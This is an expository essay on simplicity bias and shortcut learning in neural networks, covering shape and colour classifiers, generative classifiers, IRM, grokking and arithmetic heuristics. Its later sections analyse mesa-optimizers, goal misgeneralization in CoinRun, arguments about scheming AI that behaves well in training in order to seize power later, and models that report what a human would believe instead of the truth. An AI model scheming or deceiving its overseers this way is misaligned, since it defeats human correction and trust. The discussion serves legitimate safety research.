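Nothing in the designer's pictures or labels shows that she wants to sort by shape. They would be the same if she wanted to sort by colour, so they aren't evidence for one aim over the other. If two designers with these different aims give a learner the same data, it will return the same network to both, apart from chance effects, and that network will classify each blue circle wrongly for one designer or the other.

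On this argument from intention, a learner can choose a rule its designer did not want without misreading its evidence. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* with photographs of six activities. In the training photographs, each activity appears in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and in the test photographs the place changes, for example to ice. They write that, with the same photographs and labels, the task "could as well be to recognize places rather than actions".

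*ZIN* (2022) gives a general proof that two different processes can generate the same distribution of cues and labels, even though the cue that stays reliable under one is spurious under the other. It illustrates this with a set of coloured digits in which colour is the reliable cue and shape is the spurious one.

The argument shows that the learner didn't misread the labels, but not that its prior was good. If 95 of every 100 designers who collect such pictures want them sorted by shape, a prior that favours shape will satisfy 95 of them, while one that favours colour will satisfy 5. No single dataset contains that fact about designers, so the prior is the natural place for it. The people who kept to shape in the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues may have relied on a similar prior.

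### The rest of the evidence

So far, the argument has applied Occam's razor only to the labels. But a picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes 98,304 bits to write out in full, while its label takes one. If a reasoner should use all the available evidence, the learner ought to account for the pictures too, and the intended rule might then be the shortest.

For the circles and squares, this reply explains why colour would lose its advantage, but not why a learner would prefer shape. A learner that describes the pictures briefly has to record each outline anyway. It then has something like the drawing program's list of objects, in which the colour rule and the shape rule are about equally long. It will prefer the shape rule only if something in the wider evidence ties the label more closely to shape than to colour.

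### Classifiers that model the image

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(label | image) ∝ p(image | label) × p(label).

Suppose instead that 99 per cent of the designer's pictures labelled "circle" were round and 90 per cent were red, while 99 per cent of those labelled "square" were square and 90 per cent were blue. A blue circle's shape would be 99 times as probable under "circle" as under "square", and its colour 9 times as probable under "square" as under "circle". If the two labels are equally common and the two cues vary independently within each label, the odds are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, in favour of "circle". In the original collection, both cues always match the label, so there are no blue circles under either label. The answer then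 depends on how the model spreads probability over pictures it has never seen, which again depends on its prior.

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this approach on data that do contain some counterexamples. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it many times, had the model predict the noise under each possible label, and picked the label with the smallest average error. For text, they put a label marker before each comment and trained a language model to predict the words that follow. They trained these models and the ordinary classifiers from random weights.

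| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary, same source | Generative, same source | Ordinary, after shift | Generative, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The last two columns give the lowest accuracy on any group for the birds, celebrities and comments. For the satellite images, they give the lowest accuracy on any region at a later time.

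The generative classifiers did better after the shift on all five datasets. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, they also did better on ordinary test data, by about as much as the usual relation between the two scores would predict, so they may simply be better classifiers on those datasets. The celebrity and comment datasets are stronger evidence of a change in which cues the models use, because accuracy rose on the worst-served group but fell on ordinary test data.

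One of Li and colleagues' control experiments counts against the idea that accounting for all the evidence is what helps. They trained the same kind of language model with the label marker at the end of each comment instead of the beginning. This model also had to predict every word and the label. By the rules of probability,

p(text) × p(label | text) = p(label) × p(text | label),

so an ideal learner would need the same number of bits to encode the comments and labels in either order. But with the label at the end, accuracy on the worst-served group was 35.4 per cent, no better than the 35.7 per cent of a model trained to predict only the label. With the label at the beginning, it was 61.4 per cent.

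The evidence was the same, so the difference must come from how the network learns. Li and colleagues measured the size of the correction each training comment produced. In the ordinary classifier, the corrections from comments that followed the shortcut soon shrank to almost nothing, which is the starvation effect described earlier. In the generative classifier they stayed large, because it could always predict a comment's words slightly better.

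Generative classifiers also tend to rely on cues that vary little within each label. Li and colleagues show this with a linear task in which the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time. When the intended cue varied little, a classical generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, whereas logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, needed thousands. When they made the intended cue four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both before and after the shift, although the sign of the intended cue would still have been right about 95 per cent of the time. The tendency therefore helps when the intended cue is the most consistent one. If the ink on the skin photographs were more consistent than the look of the lesions, a generative classifier would presumably rely on the ink.

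Modelling the whole image can also make a classifier more sensitive to the background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that changing the colour or texture of the background cut a diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4 per cent to 76.8 and 72.4 per cent respectively. With the background removed, it scored 81.3 per cent, while OpenCLIP scored 97.1. The paper attributes this to the scoring method, which adds up errors over the whole picture, including the background. OpenCLIP learned from captioned pictures, so the comparison differs from Li and colleagues', but it makes their result look less general.

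### Records of where the data came from

Another kind of evidence is a record of which examples were collected under which conditions. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that people often destroy this record. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different groups of writers, but the compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be alike. If 80 per cent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent in another's, the difference suggests that grass is not what makes something a cow, but pooling the photographs hides this difference.

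Their method looks for a representation, meaning a set of signals computed from the image, for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σ [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ],

where the sum runs over the environments, R_e is the average loss in environment e, f is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying the output by w makes the network more or less confident. If a little more confidence would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

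Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits labelled as low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test. A classifier relying on colour would therefore need a different level of confidence in each training environment, whereas one relying on shape could use the same level in both. Ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. The new method reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test, where a network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0 per cent.

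This is a success for the designer, but Occam's razor did not produce it. A rule that is right 75 per cent of the time needs 0.811 bits per label. Colour needs 0.722 bits in the first environment and 0.469 in the second, an average of 0.595, even if the learner knows which environment each picture came from. Over 10,000 labels, colour saves about 2,160 bits, far more than the number needed to state a separate accuracy for each environment. A learner that minimised the total length would keep using colour, and would be right to if new pictures came from conditions like those in training. The records show that the link between colour and label varies, but the added demand for a rule that doesn't vary comes from the designer, who expects conditions outside the range she has sampled.

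The method also requires someone to divide the data into environments that differ enough, and the intended cue must relate to the label in the same way in all of them. Two random halves of one collection would not differ enough. If every circle is red in both of two factories, colour is as stable as shape and the tie between them remains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models that stability across the training environments carries over to new ones, but they could not extend the proof to nonlinear networks. Even for linear models, the number of environments the theorem requires can grow with the size of the representation.

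Later work found failures even in simple cases. In 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that the practical version can miss natural invariances in problems very similar to those that motivated it, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on two versions of the coloured digits. A network that gives both labels a probability of one half for every picture has this loss, and it is perfectly stable across environments but useless. With a different optimisation procedure, the same penalty brought the test losses to 0.69 and 0.47, compared with 1.44 and 0.73 for ordinary training, so part of the problem is the optimisation.

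### A grammar that is both intended and simpler

In language, the intended rule may be the simplest account of the data. The correct rule for forming English questions depends on the structure of the sentence, and on its own it looks longer than the crude rule of moving the first helping verb. But a learner that has to predict whole sentences also needs that structure for other purposes.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* tests this by training transformers to predict different parts of the same data. The five tasks included forming questions in English and German, turning active sentences into passive ones and making verbs agree with their subjects. Only networks trained to predict every word, in the original sentence as well as the answer, consistently learned the structural rule on all five tasks. Networks trained to produce only the answer, choose a verb from a list or fill in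 gaps often failed to learn it, even though they fitted the training data almost as well. The variant closest to predicting every word, in which the network predicts the answer word by word and is scored only on the answer, did equally well on some tasks.

The extra sentences contained useful evidence. In half of the question task's examples, the network only had to copy a sentence, and some of these sentences had the structure for which the two rules give different results. The network never saw the corresponding questions, so it had no counterexamples to the crude rule, but it did have to learn how such sentences are built.

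The hand-written grammars described earlier cover the agreement task. In "my zebra by the yaks swims", the structural rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", while the linear rule would make it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". The table gives each grammar's scores for simplicity and for fit to the patterns in the training sentences. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so scores closer to zero are better.

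| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any type of word may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the structural grammar has the better total score because it is simpler, with 38 production rules against 63. It also scored better than the linear grammar under all 49 alternative settings of the prior that the researchers tried. Transformers trained on these sentences produced the structural verb form nearly 100 per cent of the time when the two rules gave different forms. With only 12 patterns, the loosest grammar has the best total score, and transformers produced the structural form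 about half the time.

This is the best support for the reply from total evidence, because the score doesn't depend on what anybody intended. It also refutes the general claim that intended rules win only because the designer says so. But the linear grammar never had the best score, so the study doesn't test whether a network would learn the linear rule when an ideal learner would choose it. With 12 patterns, the structural grammar still scored better than the linear one, yet the networks showed no preference between the two rules. The researchers claim only a correlation.

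Chance also plays a larger part than it would for an ideal learner, which should choose the structural grammar every time if that grammar is better by a wide margin. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes 80 training runs for each setting of the question task, differing only in the random seed. The scores formed two clusters, so an average of 75 per cent can combine runs that mostly learned the structural rule with runs that mostly did not. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that networks behaved stably on new sentence types only if they committed to one rule, either the structural or the linear one.

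### Learning several rules and letting a person choose

When several rules fit the evidence, training could return more than one of them. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues trained many classifiers at once on the same data. Each had to fit the labels, and the training penalised any two that responded to small changes in the same parts of the input. They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier when only one of the four pictures was informative. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

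| Accuracy (%) | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All the ordinary networks relied on the digit, whatever their random seed. With the penalty, each of the other cues was learned by some networks. On the photographs of activities, the gain was small, from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent for the best of 64 networks.

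Teney and colleagues acknowledge that these figures come from choosing the best network by its results on the test conditions. They say that doing well after a distribution shift always requires information beyond ordinary training examples, and that their method only postpones the need for it until after training. A designer could supply that information by using a few pictures from the new conditions or by inspecting which part of the image each network uses.

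In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with two output layers, called heads, on a shared body. Both heads learn to fit the training labels while giving answers that are as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the network will be used. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets more of them right.

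They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appeared in front of its usual background, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. With 16 such labels, the method's worst-group accuracy was 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of ordinary networks. On collages of digits and photographs, one label was enough to identify the better head.

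Lee and colleagues argue that simplicity should not decide between rules that fit the training data equally well. They think the data give insufficient reason to prefer any of these rules, so a learner should spread its belief across all of them. Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, can favour the simpler of two rules by 1,024 to 1 even when no evidence distinguishes them. With their method, once both rules are on a short list, the designer needs only one bit of information to choose between the two heads. Getting the right rules onto the list is harder, because the unlabelled pictures must include some in which the cues point to different labels, and even then there is no guarantee that either head will match what the designer wants.

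### What the designer has to decide

A designer can turn much of her intention into evidence. She can add labelled blue circles, and a few may be enough if the two rules are similar in length. She can also record which factory each picture came from. Unlabelled pictures from the factory floor would show the learner that blue circles occur, but not how to label them.

The names of the labels are also evidence. An ordinary classifier receives "circle" and "square" as the numbers 0 and 1, so it can't use the meaning of the words. A model pretrained on captioned pictures can connect the word "circle" with round things. The names can still mislead such a model, because the designer who sorted red and blue parts also named her bins after shapes.

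Some parts of a designer's intention are decisions about what the network is for. The coloured digits can't show whether a rule that is right 75 per cent of the time everywhere is better than one that is right 85 per cent of the time under present conditions but fails when those conditions change. That depends on where the designer will use the network and how much harm a failure there would do.

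Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Many of these X-rays show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects the drain would be useful to a hospital that wants to count its treated patients. A hospital that wants to find untreated patients can add X-rays taken before treatment, and the evidence will then favour a rule based on the lung. But the hospital will know to collect them only if someone has already decided which patients the network is meant to find.

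## What simplicity can predict about the algorithms networks learn

If networks favour simple rules, it should be possible to predict what a network will learn before it is trained. Researchers have made two kinds of prediction from this. One is that a network will learn a compact general algorithm instead of a table of memorised answers. The other is that a system that takes actions will have the simplest goal compatible with its training.

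### Addition on a clock

The clearest case of a compact algorithm comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on the answers to a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 8 comes after 7.

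A plain list of answers takes log2(113) = 6.82 bits per pair, or about 26,000 bits for the 3,831 training pairs. The general rule takes one line in an ordinary programming language. The network had more than 220,000 weights, which was plenty to store the list, and at first it memorised the training pairs, soon getting all of them right while doing badly on the others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

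Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was computing. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles, which the network does with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. Each possible answer c gets a score that is roughly a weighted sum of the terms

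cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The right answer scores highest because it makes every cosine equal 1. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score only 0.15 per cent less, but with several, a wrong answer that does well on one wave does badly on another. This network used five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any of them from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only these five lowered it. Specifying which five of the 56 available waves the network uses takes about 22 bits, and the remaining steps are the same for any five.

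The general method developed gradually. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circle method grew alongside the memorised answers, with no visible effect on accuracy. The network then lost the memorised answers, and its performance on new pairs jumped only at that point.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the circle method needs smaller weights than the list. With a weaker penalty the change took much longer, and without any regularisation it never happened. (They cite other work from 2022 arguing that grokking can happen without an explicit penalty.) A learner that minimised total description length would have dropped the list in every case, since both rules give the same answers on the training pairs and the circle method is thousands of bits shorter. Simplicity therefore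 predicted the outcome only when combined with the right training procedure. In the examples of Puli and colleagues, small weights could favour the shortcut because there were only a few exceptions to memorise, whereas here there were 3,831 answers.

Simplicity also does not predict which general method a network will find. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that fully connected networks with one hidden layer used every available wave, while transformers used far fewer. They also found that changing the training settings produced different circuits. The paper itself argues that one abstract algorithm underlies these variants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves' emergence to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences between the starting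 weights give some features an advantage.

### Why there was no cheap shortcut

In modular addition, knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer, because all 113 answers remain equally common. Knowing which block of ten each number belongs to narrows the sum to 19 values, so an efficient code needs about 4.0 bits per answer instead of 6.8. Over the training set, this saves roughly 10,700 bits and leaves 15,400. The exact rule takes little extra length to describe and removes the remaining bits, so a two-part learner would have hardly any use for the rough rule.

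With photographs, a simple rule usually loses much less accuracy. Grass predicts most of the "cow" labels, while a rule for recognising the animal is far longer and corrects only the few remaining errors. Colour predicts every label for the red circles and blue squares, leaving no errors to correct.

The random choice of training pairs mattered too. If the experimenters had used only pairs that repeat a number, such as 7 and 7, "double the first number" would have fitted every example while ignoring half of the input. The task would still have been "add and wrap round at 113", but that would no longer have been the simplest rule that fitted the data. A forecast based on the shortest statement of the task would be the same in both cases.

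A prediction based on simplicity could also go wrong by assuming the wrong description language. In Python, the natural short program adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, but the network used sine and cosine waves. As with Paren's parity rule, being short in Python is weak evidence that a rule is short for the network.

### Arithmetic in language models

Ordinary addition and subtraction also have short exact algorithms, such as the column methods children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models use anything similar when they answer a prompt like "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024.

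The researchers replaced the signals in one component at a time with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the full model's performance on problems it got right. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a simple numerical rule. One neuron, for example, was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely. Several such rules together can pick out an answer that none of them gives alone. If one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are boosted by both, and a third neuron can make one of these the most likely.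 The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers. These heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training.

Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models add with waves, much as the small transformer did. Nikankin and colleagues accept that finding but regard the waves as one part of a more complex mechanism. They also point out that the models in the 2024 study had extra training on arithmetic, which may well have moved them closer to a single method.

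The rough rule for blocks of ten suggests why a language model might collect heuristics. It provides about 40 per cent of the saving that the exact rule offers, so learning it helps immediately. Arithmetic is also a small part of a language model's training text, and training may never replace many useful partial rules with one exact rule. This explanation is a conjecture, since Nikankin and colleagues did not compare the lengths of the two solutions in the model's own description language. Their result counts against the forecast that a language model will learn the shortest program for arithmetic, but the bag of heuristics may still have been the simplest solution available to these models. The result also applies only to immediate answers, because a model that writes out its working can follow the column method.

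### The simplest goal compatible with training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies both forecasts to systems that act. It starts from the claim that training favours compact policies, or rules for choosing actions. A list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits, while a program that searches for a path through any maze may be fairly short. Training that favours short programs could therefore produce a general maze solver even if it used only one maze. Such a system, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, searches for actions that score well on some objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how strongly realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

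Training tests only a system's actions, so it can't distinguish the intended objective from others that lead to the same actions. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. A system whose objective is to have the lamp on and one whose objective is to have the button pressed will both press it as often as they can. Many objectives usually match the intended one in this way, so the researchers expect that in most cases several wrong objectives will be simpler than any right one. They compare this with evolution. People care about food and pain, which they sense directly, whereas caring about the spread of their genes would have required an inborn model of DNA.

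They add that if an objective's length determines how easily training reaches it, then ruling out every shorter objective becomes exponentially harder as the intended one gets longer. An objective of 20 bits has about a million shorter rivals. But a single training situation can eliminate many rivals at once. If each situation eliminates half of those left, about twenty are enough for a million rivals. Likewise, the number of examples the Occam bound requires grows in proportion to a rule's length. The surviving rivals differ from the intended objective only in situations that training rarely or never includes. The argument about goals is therefore an argument about shortcuts, and it depends as much on the coverage of the training data as on simplicity.

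### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned such a shortcut in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agent still played competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

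"Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level, just as colour and shape predicted the same labels for the circles and squares. In a variant even closer to that example, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape.

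The agent went for the coin much more often when 2 per cent of the training levels were counterexamples, with the coin placed at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent found coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. In another maze of Langosco and colleagues, where the target was a piece of cheese, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large region in training.

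Simplicity is a plausible explanation for why the agent learned "go right", but the experiment does not test it. Langosco and colleagues say the rule appears to be easier to learn because the agent learned it. They did not measure the length of either rule independently of that result.

It is also unclear whether the agent had one goal. One part of it chose actions, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. Its actions therefore fitted the goal "go right", while its estimates fitted "reach the wall". A forecast that the agent will adopt the simplest goal is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the goal is inferred from the actions or the estimates.

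More recent work shows that the training procedure affects whether a network learns the wrong goal, even though it doesn't change the length of any goal's description. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* attributes such errors to training that tolerates small losses of average reward. It proves that training avoids them if it gets close enough to minimising the worst expected shortfall in reward, because rare situations then count as much as common ones.

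### Is pretending simpler?

A more alarming prediction is scheming, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can later gain power for a goal its trainers don't share. If a system understands that training will change it when it scores badly, almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to score well, so almost any such goal is compatible with its training.

Many arguments for expecting this are counting arguments. According to *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay from May 2026, their general form is that we should expect an X if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) assesses the counting argument for scheming alongside a version based on simplicity. In the simplicity version, training can give a schemer a very simple goal because a schemer can have any of a huge number of goals, while an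 honest system needs a fairly specific one.

Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of an algorithm's simplicity: the length of a program that would reproduce it and the number of parameters the network uses for it. He mostly relies on the second, because training has to allocate parameters. By this measure, he thinks the advantage of a simpler goal is probably tiny. A system capable of scheming already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so its goal only has to point to one of them. If it has 2^50 concepts, a pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

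Scheming also takes extra computation, since the system has to work out that good behaviour serves its purpose. If this takes ten of the 10,000 steps available for each input, it uses 0.1 per cent of the computation. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy but concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He still thinks the number of possible scheming goals is a reason to take scheming seriously.

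Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training uses simplicity. If simplicity matters only because it frees up capacity, 50 bits is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters. But if simplicity is a selection criterion of its own, and training behaves as though it drew functions from a prior proportional to 2^(−length), 50 bits corresponds to odds of about 10^15 to 1, and more training data of the same kind would not change those odds. The schemer's extra reasoning would then count against it too, since any machinery that reasoning needs makes the schemer's description longer. Carlsmith distinguishes these two possibilities but does not settle which is right.

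Carlsmith also doubts that training strongly favours the simplest possible goal. If it did, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, merely because hydrogen was the easiest concept to point to, which he finds hard to believe. He adds that a preference for simplicity may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but that this reason does not apply to goals, since there is no true goal for a simple one to match.

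Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach because a parallel argument would show that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers on other inputs, yet such networks do generalise. We therefore learn little from counting possibilities unless we know how likely training is to select each one.

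They parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. A network could fit its training examples and give the same answer to every other input, which sounds simpler than being right everywhere. This parody works less well because the network must store its training answers. For 992 sums, that could take around 14,000 bits, far more than a rule for addition. Simplicity therefore predicts generalisation here, as a commenter on the essay also argues. A schemer wouldn't need to store answers, since it could work out how to behave from its understanding of the training process.

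Belrose and Pope also argue that networks' known biases count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer under control. They doubt that a network stores a goal separately from the rest of its machinery. They think it learns many context-dependent heuristics, and people describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. The arithmetic neurons and the CoinRun agent both fit this view fairly well.

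But networks' success on unseen sums does not show that they will learn the intended goal. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels like those it had trained on, yet it had learned a shortcut. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted performance even on fairly different test sets. This is evidence that severe failures are less common than counting arguments would suggest, though the coloured-digit example shows that they happen.

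### Reporting what a person would believe

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief could fool the camera, and the system's internal model might represent the theft even though the camera's picture looks normal. The trainers want the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", so they train it on cases where they know the answer.

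Two rules fit those cases. The system can report what its own model implies, or it can predict what a person looking at the picture would believe. The rules agree whenever the person is right, so predicting the person's belief is a shortcut. It may also be the shorter rule. A description of how people form beliefs might be long, but it need not grow as the system becomes more capable, whereas a translation from the system's concepts into human ones might have to. But if the system already represents the diamond in a convenient form, pointing to that representation could take very few bits. The system may also have an equally convenient model of people, so either rule could be shorter.

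Errors by the trainers would break the tie in favour of the shortcut. If people misjudge 1 per cent of the training cases in predictable ways, the honest rule needs about 0.081 extra bits per label to encode the errors, or roughly 810 bits over 10,000 labels. A rule that perfectly predicts human belief needs no extra bits once learned. Adding more data with the same errors increases the honest rule's disadvantage, and even a learner that ignored simplicity would choose the shortcut because it fits the labels better. To favour the honest rule, the trainers need cases that would fool a person but whose true answer they know by other means.

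### What a forecast has to specify

Both kinds of forecast require knowing which rules compete, how complex each is in the network's description language, how well each predicts in training, how much data there is, and how training searches for a solution. Marty and colleagues had all of this information for their coloured digits, and their measure of complexity included the effect of the training procedure. The table applies this list to modular addition and CoinRun.

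| | Modular addition | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules | List of answers; rough rule for blocks of ten; circle method | Go right; reach the wall; get the coin |
| Cost | 6.82 bits per listed answer; 22 bits to choose five waves, plus fixed steps of unknown length | Unknown |
| Predictivity in training | List and circle method always right; rough rule only narrows the answer | All three succeed until some coins move |
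| Amount of data | 3,831 pairs | Number of levels, and how many have a moved coin |
| Training procedure | Gradient descent with a penalty on large weights | Trial and error, which may tolerate small losses of reward |

For modular addition, the entries support a definite forecast. The network should end up with a general method if the fixed steps of the circle method take well under 26,000 bits, and if training penalises large weights and runs for long enough. A network that kept its list under those conditions would refute this. The forecast does not cover when the change will come, which Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict either.

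The description lengths of the two rules in CoinRun are unknown. An experimenter could estimate them by training new agents on levels where only one of the rules earns the reward, and counting how many levels each agent needs. Suppose there are 100,000 training levels and "go right" misses the coin in 2 per cent of them. Correcting its errors then takes about 0.141 bits per level, or 14,100 bits, so a two-part learner would switch to the coin rule if it were less than 14,100 bits longer than "go right". An agent that tolerates a 2 per cent loss of reward might not switch even then. Availability could also make the prediction wrong, for example if the coin were only a few pixels wide.

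The forecast of scheming has larger gaps. It compares whole classes of systems, and its estimates of their complexity are guesses based on a hypothetical set of concepts. It assumes that these classes perform equally well in training, so the outcome depends entirely on their complexity and on the training procedure, which the forecast doesn't specify. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, and that figure requires the same missing measurements.
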